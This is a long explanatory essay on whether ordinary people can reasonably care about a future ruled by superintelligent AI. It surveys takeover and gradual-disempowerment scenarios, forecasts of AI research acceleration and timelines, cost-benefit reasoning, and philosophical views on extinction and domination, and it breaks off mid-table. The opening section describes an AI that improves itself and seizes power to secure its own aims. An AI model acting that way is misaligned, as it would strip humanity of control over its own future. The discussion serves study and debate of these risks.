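# Is it reasonable to care about a distant future governed by superintelligent AI?

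## What does it mean to care about a future governed by a superintelligence?

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about how humanity would fare if machines came to outthink it. Much of the argument is about whether anyone will build such machines, how soon, and how safe they would be. A smaller part is about whether people with ordinary moral commitments to family, neighbours and strangers in trouble can reasonably care about a future in which an AI decides how humanity lives, or whether that future is too far from their lives to deserve their care.

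Suppose a parent has two jobs, a rent increase due in March and a six-year-old daughter who is struggling to read. When a friend tells her that an AI may one day govern humanity, she answers that this has nothing to do with real life. Her answer is easy to sympathise with but hard to assess, because she could mean that no such AI will exist, that it would never affect anyone she knows, that she can do nothing about it, or that she has no time or energy to think about it this month. Some of these are claims about the world, while others are about morality or her current circumstances.

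### Superintelligence, and what it might be to govern

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. This adapts a definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Bostrom's original covers any intellect, artificial or not. The definition concerns only performance, so a superintelligence may or may not be conscious or have goals that suit people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else.

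We say a superintelligence, or a group of them, governs if its decisions determine how humanity lives, whether or not it holds formal office.

In the plainest case, a superintelligence rules openly. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a scenario in which an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellions, and an AI army removes any chance of a coup. Before dying, the leader hands control to an AI successor programmed with the leader's goals. The successor could monitor every part of society and copy itself indefinitely, so its rule would never have to end because of a death or a disputed succession. The paper also describes a takeover without a dictator, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more capable than people, then seizes power to secure its own aims.

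At the other extreme, nobody visibly rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that states look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, as workers, and as soldiers and police who can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and can be less accountable to them. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, the same could happen everywhere. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Voters, and then the politicians as well, could lose control of the important decisions without anyone planning it or staging a coup.

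*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end point, where people keep the vote and formal authority but real power has moved to automated processes that run the same way whether or not people take part. The paper attributes this to a loop in which institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more. People then lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually they cannot contest the decisions even if they want to.

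The gradual story requires only machines that do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. It becomes a story about government by superintelligence once the systems making the decisions are capable enough to count as superintelligent. One criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

Such rule is not cruel by definition. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which crime falls, public services improve and people may even grow richer while their influence shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Whether the loss is reversible is what matters for the long run. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose for good the power to decide their collective course. *How Could AI Eliminate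 Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost their influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A country under military occupation meets the first condition, but it may well regain its influence. Kulveit and colleagues class permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so it falls under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

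### Five ways to be remote

"Nothing to do with real life" is a remark about distance. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, the psychologists Trope and Liberman (2010) measure distance from the self in the here and now by time, space, social distance and hypotheticality. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a study of how people perceive climate change, describes these dimensions more plainly as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all.

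Distance in space hardly matters for a future governed by a superintelligence, because its rule would reach the parent's own street. That future is still distant in how little it resembles everyday experience and how little anyone can do about it. Remoteness here means distance from everyday life in time, social ties, familiarity, likelihood or power to influence.

These distances vary independently. Trope and Liberman, quoted in the blog post *Near-Far Summary*, point out that an event long ago need not have happened far away or to a stranger, or be improbable. The same is true of future events. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future begins about a hundred years after the moment of decision. Suppose the parent's daughter has a child in 2054. That grandchild would be seventy-two in 2126, when the far future begins by this definition. The grandchild's old age is distant from the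 parent in time, but the parent's tie to the grandchild is about as close as a tie to an unborn person can be.

The timing of this future is also awkward, because it could begin soon while most of it lies extremely far off. A governing superintelligence might arrive within the parent's lifetime (forecasts differ) and, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, keep power for as long as civilisation lasts.

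Some parts of a single scenario can be more familiar than others. A body of law that no human can follow is strange, but many people already live as a daughter might in that future, with no say over the rules they live under. Some critics treat the strangeness as decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites one of them, Fearon, who asks how anyone could constructively define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of.

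An event can be close to someone and still be unlikely. A fire in the parent's building tonight is close in time and place and involves people she loves, but it is very improbable. Closeness doesn't guarantee influence either. The interest rate behind her rent increase affects her directly, but she has no control over it. Influence over a future can also shrink as that future approaches. Greaves and MacAskill describe "persistent states", conditions that tend to last an extremely long time once the world has entered them. On their account, the chance to make a difference comes before the world settles into one.

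Philosophers and economists use the terms "pure time preference" and "partiality" for two ways distance can reduce concern. Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes this from the more practical concern that one might not live to enjoy a later benefit. Partiality means giving extra weight to people with whom one has a special relationship, as the parent does when she buys her daughter shoes before buying them for anyone else.

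### Feeling, judging and paying

Moral concern means treating someone's interests as mattering in their own right. A landlord who repairs the boiler only to avoid a lawsuit shows no moral concern for the tenants. Concern can be a feeling, a judgement that someone's interests matter, or a willingness to give something up for them, and people often have one without the others.

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) describes valuing something as more than believing it is valuable. It normally also includes being susceptible to emotions about the thing, sensing that those emotions are deserved, and being ready to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Someone who grants that the people of 2126 matter, but feels nothing about them and would do nothing for them, has only the belief.

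The parent may be in roughly that position. If her friend asked whether it would matter that her great-grandchildren had no voice in how they lived, she might well say yes, though she does not lie awake over it. We can't infer from either fact whether she would give five dollars a month or change her vote over it. In ordinary speech, "caring" can mean judging that something matters, worrying about it, or acting on it, so two people can agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she cares.

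### May, must, and first

Claims about caring for a future governed by superintelligence vary in strength. The weakest is that caring is permissible, so a person who does so makes no moral or rational mistake. A stronger claim is that caring is required, so someone who gives the interests at stake no weight is doing something wrong. The strongest is that this concern should come first, ahead of personal needs such as rent and other problems such as malaria and climate change.

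An argument can refute a strong claim without refuting a weaker one. Suppose somebody proved that the parent is right to put her daughter's reading ahead of the fate of humanity. That would refute the claim that the fate of humanity comes first for her. She might still be permitted, or even obliged, to care about both, because she can give humanity's fate some weight without giving it the most. Likewise, showing that she is permitted to care about humanity's fate would not establish that she is obliged to.

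Public statements often take a middle position. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which many leading researchers signed and which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, calls for making that risk "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. This goes well beyond saying that worry is permissible, but it doesn't rank the risk above all others.

### False, low priority or trivial

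Dismissals of the concern vary just as much. Someone who calls it false denies a claim it rests on, such as that anyone could build such a system or that it would take power. Someone who calls it a low priority may accept all of those claims, and still thinks the concern deserves some attention, but ranks other things above it. Someone who calls it trivial thinks it does not merit serious attention and that a sensible adult would be a little embarrassed to have it.

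*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasoning, shows the range of actual opinions. One speaker argues that, after a century of robot-takeover fiction, public fear reflects culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger. This comes close to calling the concern false. Another argues that a biological catastrophe would be worse than extinction by AI, and deserves more concern, because it would kill everything on Earth and leave too little time for anything more meaningful to arise. This view ranks AI extinction lower but still treats it as a serious risk. A third speaker traces talk of existential risk to the status anxiety of prominent men in science who have usually been the cleverest people in the room. This is the closest to calling the concern trivial, because it shifts attention from the risk to the people who worry about it.

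Many dismissals of this concern combine a factual claim with a value judgment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a common reaction that the scenarios are too improbable or too far off to be worth worrying about. Even if the scenarios are improbable or distant, the judgment that they therefore don't deserve concern needs its own defence, since people fit smoke alarms against fires they don't expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asked separately how probable people thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and how high a priority preventing one should be.

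The parent's reply fits any of the three. If she means that she has no time for it this year, she is ranking her priorities, and her friend may not disagree with her.

### Caring without longtermism

Discussions of the distant future often turn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that far-future effects usually matter most in deciding what to do.

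Greaves and MacAskill split the strong view into a claim about the value of our options and a claim about what we ought to do. In the precise version of the value claim, they hold that in the most important decisions facing people today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. These are prospective benefits, judged by what is known at the time of choosing. The claim is comparative, and they do not say that the good people can do now is small. Their case relies heavily on the vast number of people who may yet live. In its basic form, it also relies on aggregation, which means adding up many people's benefits or harms to weigh them against those of others. Many people do not respond to numbers in that way. Psychologists use the term "scope insensitivity" for responding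 almost equally to problems that differ greatly in the number of people affected.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson uses "longtermism" for a claim only about value, that is, about which outcomes or risky prospects are better. A longtermist in this sense need not believe that anyone ought to do what is best for the long term. Neither definition mentions AI, and a longtermist could think effort is better spent on asteroids or pandemics than on AI.

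A person can also reject both views and still care about a future under superintelligence. She might think that future people count but that improving their prospects is not one of her key priorities. Or her reasons might have little to do with promoting the general good. Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from attachments we already have and from a wish to preserve what we value. For example, a teacher who loves a language and wants people to speak it in two centuries has reason to care who or what will run the schools.

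She might not be thinking of future generations at all. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that, for anyone under about fifty, an AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know", and that nobody needs a theory about the year 30,000 to mind that. MacAskill replied that such risks matter enormously even in the near term, but he worried that people who think only of the present generation might notice how much a well-behaved superintelligence could do for them, judge the danger small by comparison, and want to speed AI up. Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already born, and argues that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because these people are already dying of age and disease and a superintelligence might save them.

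## Is superintelligence still a matter for the distant future?

When the parent says that rule by a superintelligence has nothing to do with real life, she may be assuming that it is a long way off. In November 2026 two groups of forecasters brought forward their dates for superintelligence, or for the stages just before it, to 2027 or 2028. One group did so mainly because of a measurement at a single company.

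### A measurement at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to study whether AI was speeding up AI research there. METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

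METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index of the models' test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

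The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise an unchanged pace, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

A company can speed up progress temporarily by buying more computers, so the cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding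 alarmed people because if AI helps to build better AI, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

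### From a doubling to a date

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress implies a far larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

A model's abilities depend on training compute and on better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each used to contribute one step of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two steps to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, triple what they did before. Cotra allows for anything between a doubling and a tripling.

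Better methods, in turn, come from researchers' labour and from the computing power they use for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

rate of progress in methods = √(labour × experimental computing power).

If experimental computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates a speed-up of very roughly ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

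If the effect compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour mattered less than experiments, and progress grew only with the cube root of labour, researchers would already have to be working eight to twenty-seven times faster to explain the present pace, and each further doubling would be harder to achieve.

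In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's finding to forecast when AI will reach two milestones. They write for the AI Futures Project, which produced the widely read scenario "AI 2027". The first milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

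The authors estimate from METR's figures that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

| What they extended or adjusted | When it gives a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
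| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The full model's date moved later when the authors also required it to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Most of the methods draw on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The authors published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

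Neither milestone is quite superintelligence, which has to exceed the best humans by a wide margin. A superintelligence also would not govern from the day it existed. People might keep it out of important decisions for years, or they might already have handed many of those decisions to earlier AI systems.

Sentinel, another forecasting group, asked its forecasters when superintelligence would arrive, defined as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe. The forecasters disagreed widely. Their median dates were originally 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, and the most sceptical forecaster's range extended to "never". The middle date was 2031, but the group moved its date to about 2028 in November, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

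### How far to trust the dates

Forecasts like these have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's authors. From late 2022 his median date for AI that can do most human work was 2027, and in February 2025 he moved it to 2028. He later put a narrower milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought that milestone forward to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Twelve weeks later they revised those dates sharply. The dates will probably move again, given how often they have changed.

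Still, recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than exaggerated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good predictions. These forecasts covered only the near future, so the comparison does not show that anyone can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

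The public also tends to expect slower progress than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

Her six-year-old daughter will be eight in 2028 and thirty in 2050, the latest of Sentinel's original medians. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2050, her daughter would live with it for most of her adult life.

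### "We have no idea how to create such machines"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, thinks this discussion has lost touch with engineering. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he says, it is many key innovations away, and making large language models bigger will not be enough. He thinks AI companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out how to build one. He sees this as a futurist idea, around since the 1960s, that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

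Newport published this on 10 September 2026, eight weeks before METR's assessment. He is right that nobody has a blueprint, and METR did not supply one. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. A company could double its progress on those tasks and still get stuck on work where success is hard to define, such as running a health ministry.

His reply to recursive self-improvement has held up less well. In September he could fairly call it a story that technologists tell. METR has since estimated how much AI contributes to research at a particular company, giving a range of uncertainty and listing the evidence it could not disclose. One may doubt the estimate, but it addresses the details. Companies are also improving language models in ways other than making them bigger. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: the initial training of large models, reinforcement learning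 (training by reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software around them so that they can act as agents.

Even if Newport is right that many innovations are missing, the time to superintelligence also depends on how quickly researchers find them, and METR's finding is about the pace of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that ten are missing and each would have taken two years at the old pace. Superintelligence would then be twenty years away at that pace, ten at double the pace, and less than ten if the pace keeps rising. However, some innovations may depend on slow experiments that AI can't speed up.

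Also, calling superintelligence a fairy tale, as Newport's title does, takes more knowledge than he says anybody has. If nobody knows what is missing, nobody can tell how much is. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast of 2027, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is sure superintelligence won't happen by 2040.

Newport still sees reasons to worry. He blames the pursuit of superintelligence for reckless experiments, including OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 that led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He expects more incidents like this, but not extinction. Even if he is right about superintelligence, gradual disempowerment remains possible, because it could begin with much less capable machines.

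### Does the worry need distant people at all?

If forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon are even roughly right, most of the people at risk are already alive, including the parent, her daughter and the friend who brought the subject up. Brown (2026) reported in September, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

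Some participants in online forums about AI safety conclude from this that anyone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously should talk about the next few years and leave out the distant future. They argue that most people barely care about what might happen in twenty years, let alone twenty thousand, and that persuading them to care would be slow and unlikely to succeed, whereas people already care very much whether they and their children die.

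This is sensible advice about persuasion, but other participants dispute what it assumes about people. They think people neglect the world of twenty years from now largely because they can't see how their actions today would affect it. People might care much more if they had a concrete choice and a vivid picture of each outcome. The parent, for example, already puts up with a second job partly for a daughter who will be twenty-six in twenty years.

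A bigger difficulty is that near-term interests don't always favour caution. AI might make life much better for several years and only then leave people dead or powerless. Someone who cares only about the next few years would welcome it. Even over a full lifetime, Bostrom's argument about people already dying of age and disease can favour taking a large risk. Whether near-term interests favour caution depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it would come and how much good AI would do first.

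The argument is also about what will motivate people, which differs from what they have reason to care about. If most voters ignored the people of 2126, a campaigner would have a reason not to mention them, but those people's interests could still matter.

### What a government should pay to protect the living

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the near-term case more precise in a chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes. They use cost-benefit analysis, which officials also use for road safety and air pollution, and consider mainly the effects on people alive now.

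The method needs a price for reducing the risk of death, which economists usually estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, though it does not mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million.

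This hypothetical example uses illustrative figures that do not come from the chapter. A country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, has a programme that cuts everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 lives saved in expectation

340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

"In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes. The programme would almost certainly make no difference to who lives, but it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the entire country, which averages out to 340,000 lives. On this reckoning the government should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 a person, without counting anyone born after today. The parent and her daughter could not pay their $20,000 share, so a real programme would have to raise the money through taxes based on what people can afford.

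The calculation depends on the reduction in risk, not the overall level of risk. Cutting the danger from 20% to 19.9% is worth as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.9%, and a 20% danger that nobody can reduce justifies no spending on prevention. The argument therefore depends less on agreement about how likely doom is, but it depends heavily on how much a given programme would help, which nobody has measured. If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the programme would save 3,400 lives in expectation and be worth $34 billion, which is still a large budget for AI safety.

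A full analysis would also have to count the deaths the programme might cause. Suppose it works by delaying advanced AI for a year, and the AI would have prevented 400,000 deaths from disease in that time. The delay would then be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents. Anyone who thinks AI will bring medical progress that fast could accept every step of the argument and still oppose the programme.

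The calculation above counts only deaths, so it would show no loss if a superintelligence took power and kept everyone alive and well fed, even though people would no longer govern themselves. Officials could try to put a price on self-government too, but they would learn little about its value from what people are willing to pay for seat belts and smoke alarms.

### What stays remote

None of this requires an unusual interest in the far future. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, note that familiar appeals to think long-term, such as those about climate change, concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. Longtermism is concerned with effects thousands or even millions of years away. Apart from "never", every date Sentinel's forecasters gave falls within the range of ordinary long-term planning, and most are within thirty years.

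The consequences could reach much further. Suppose a superintelligence takes power in 2030 and governs for 500 years. Only 96 of those years come before the far future begins in 2126. The daughter would be 106 by then, but she will probably have died. Almost everyone alive during the remaining 404 years, about four-fifths of the total, has not yet been born.

Concern for the living will often protect future generations too, since preventing a catastrophe in 2030 is good for both. But their interests can conflict. Imagine that a superintelligence offers everyone now alive a long, healthy and prosperous life, on condition that no later generation may ever change its rules. Accepting might well pass a cost-benefit analysis that counts only the living. If the parent hesitates because of what it would mean for her great-grandchildren, she is giving weight to people she will probably never meet.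 Whether she may give them less weight because they live later is a separate question, but her generation would make the choice and later ones could not reverse it.

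## What would be at stake for people with ordinary values?

The stakes of such a choice depend on what happens afterwards. A superintelligence might kill everyone. It might keep people comfortable but give them no say in how they live. Or there might be a rich civilisation so strange that the parent would hardly recognise it as human. She could lose something different in each case, and only some of these losses depend on how many people are still to come.

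### If everyone dies

The worst part is that her daughter would die, and so would everyone else's, which takes no philosophy to see. Scheffler asks whether extinction would take anything from people beyond their own lives and the lives of those they love. He uses "the afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death, and he asks how people would behave without it.

Suppose you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that most people would feel dismay at this news, and that much of what they were doing would begin to seem pointless. He expects few to be indifferent on the grounds that they would already be dead, and few to weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture to decide whether the news was good or bad. A cancer researcher, for example, would lose most of her reason to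 look for a cure that may be decades away, because its value lies mainly in sparing many people over a long time. Her own death doesn't take away that reason, since researchers work cheerfully towards cures they don't expect to live to see.

The asteroid also kills everyone the researcher loves, and that alone might explain her reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. In this "infertility scenario", people live out their lives, and humanity ends with the last of them. James imagines that most people would sink into apathy and lose interest even in pleasures with no obvious connection to posterity. Scheffler finds the core of this story plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to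 pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

If that is right, people's ability to go on valuing things seems, oddly, to depend more on strangers being born than on their own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new is born.

A selfish explanation is that the youngest would have nobody to nurse them in old age. Scheffler thinks this has some merit. But he imagines robots that look after the last generation, and finds it incredible that these robots would be enough for people to face the end calmly.

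The conjecture is a guess about how people would react, and it relies on a novel. When surveys have asked how bad extinction would be, people's answers have changed with the wording. Scheffler also allows exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably still matter to them. The parent would still comfort her daughter after a nightmare, though she might find it harder to say why the girl should become a teacher.

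### Do people already care?

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, used the infertility scenario in a lecture to new students there. She asked them to think about the years from roughly 2200, when their grandchildren will probably all have died, to 5000. Then she asked them to imagine "Sterilovirus", an infection that has already reached everyone on Earth and whose only effect is sterility. When she pictures the world that follows, with empty cities and nobody left to read anything, she feels sick.

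Callard was surprised that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which tries to persuade readers to accept longtermism, never uses this thought experiment. She sees no need to browbeat people into caring about something when one can show them that they already care about it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is unusual to care about unborn strangers. It doesn't establish longtermism, though, because the parent could feel sick at the thought of Sterilovirus and still put nearly everything else first.

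It is also unclear how far ahead the feeling reaches. A different version of the virus might lie dormant and sterilise only people born after 2200. The parent, her daughter and her grandchildren would all live out their lives among children. If this version troubles her far less, her horror at the original virus was mostly about the next few generations. Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's published lectures in Boston Review, suspects that each person needs humanity to last only a few generations beyond their own death. Protecting people later than that would then depend on ordinary benevolence, which he thinks is in short supply.

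The reaction may also not be moral concern at all. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, two philosophers who commented on the lectures, thought Scheffler had found a self-regarding reason to want successors, since our own lives would feel less meaningful without them. In one of Scheffler's own examples, an all-powerful being offers people in the infertile world a choice between restoring humanity's future and taking a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity has one. Anyone who wanted successors only to keep up her own spirits could take the drug. Scheffler thinks people would not regard the two offers as equally good. If he is right, they want future people to exist and not just the comfort of expecting them.

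### "It will all end anyway"

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. If the end of humanity would make much of life pointless, and humanity is certain to end, Alvy seems to be right.

Scheffler replies that people plainly don't react like Alvy. To keep their equanimity, they need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after they die, but not for ever. He admits he isn't sure they have a reason for this. He guesses that billions of years are so far outside the scale on which people judge what matters that they don't know how to think about them.

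That explains why people do their homework, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Callard and Johnston both see a logical problem, which Callard compares to a pyramid scheme and Johnston to a Ponzi scheme. Suppose a generation's lives have value only if the next generation's lives do. The last generation has no successors, so its lives have no value. Then neither do the lives of the generation before it, and so on back to the present. The conclusion is the same whether the last generation lives in 2100 or a billion years from now.

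The argument works only if everything of value depends on successors, and Johnston thinks much of it does not. He lists eating, dancing, raising children, conversation and helping people in distress, all of which are good now whatever happens later. Scheffler's conjecture covers many activities but not all, so it can survive this objection in a weaker form, in which extinction would make some activities pointless but not others. Alvy also overlooks that people can have reason to mind humanity ending soon even if it must end eventually, just as a woman who knows she will die by ninety still has reason to mind dying at forty.

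Callard's own solution is that humanity is on a quest to find out how to live. Dying out now would be like dying with a book half written. A quest can finish, so its value doesn't have to pass down an endless line of generations. She considers human rights a large step forward and thinks most of the work is still to come. She also wants people to know the answer for themselves instead of copying whoever is nearby. If the quest requires that, a superintelligence that correctly told everyone how to live would not complete it for them.

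### If people live well and have no say

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect that people would survive in comfort. Humans treat factory-farmed animals badly because they get meat and eggs from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such motive to make them suffer. Keeping them alive and well would take almost none of the resources it could control, so slight goodwill would be enough. The post compares this to how people might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it took few resources and carried no risk. Such goodwill might come from training on human writing. But an AI with only slight goodwill would have little reason to give people more than a tiny share of its resources or any of its power.

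One reader of the post objected that the balance is delicate, since people would die out if the AI valued them a little less, and it would share power with them if it valued them a little more. Another recalled an analogy that compares the sunlight reaching Earth, for a superintelligence, to a couple of dollars for a billionaire, and billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. A third replied that people do spend some effort on saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's effort would be plenty. The post's argument makes comfortable disempowerment a serious possibility, but "baseline" is too strong a word for an outcome that happens only if the amount the AI values people falls within a limited range.

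The post measures the loss mainly in resources. It estimates that Earth's descendants could reach about four billion galaxies, and a disempowered humanity would get a tiny share of them. The parent may well feel that she can manage without galaxies, but a different loss would affect her daughter.

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) draws on the Roman republic's idea that a slave is unfree because there is a master, however much the master allows. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he described the Romans' favourite illustration, a slave whose master is so kindly and gullible that the slave can do almost anything.

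Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's definition of domination to superintelligence. On this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect people's interests as those people see them. A democratic government interferes with its citizens all the time, but they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would dominate people even if it consulted them on everything and did as they asked.

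Sparrow admits that republican intuitions are strained to their limit if the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. But he argues that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be incapable of acting against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build in such a limit. Fixing its motives permanently would create another danger, because its idea of people's interests might drift away from theirs.

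Challenging a decision also takes some understanding of it. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always rested on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. A voter who disagrees with a finance minister can find an economist to check the figures. If no human could check a superintelligence's figures, a right of appeal would be worth much less.

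### Aligning humans with ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer explores whether people could keep control of a superintelligent AI by telling it what they want. He puts humans in the AI's place, imagining that ants had somehow managed to make humans serve them, and writes short memoirs by those humans. He assumes that the technical problem is solved and the humans do as the ants specified. The ants set different terms in each memoir.

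| What the humans may do for the ants | How it goes |
|---|---|
| Only jobs an ant can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease strikes, and the humans have never studied disease |
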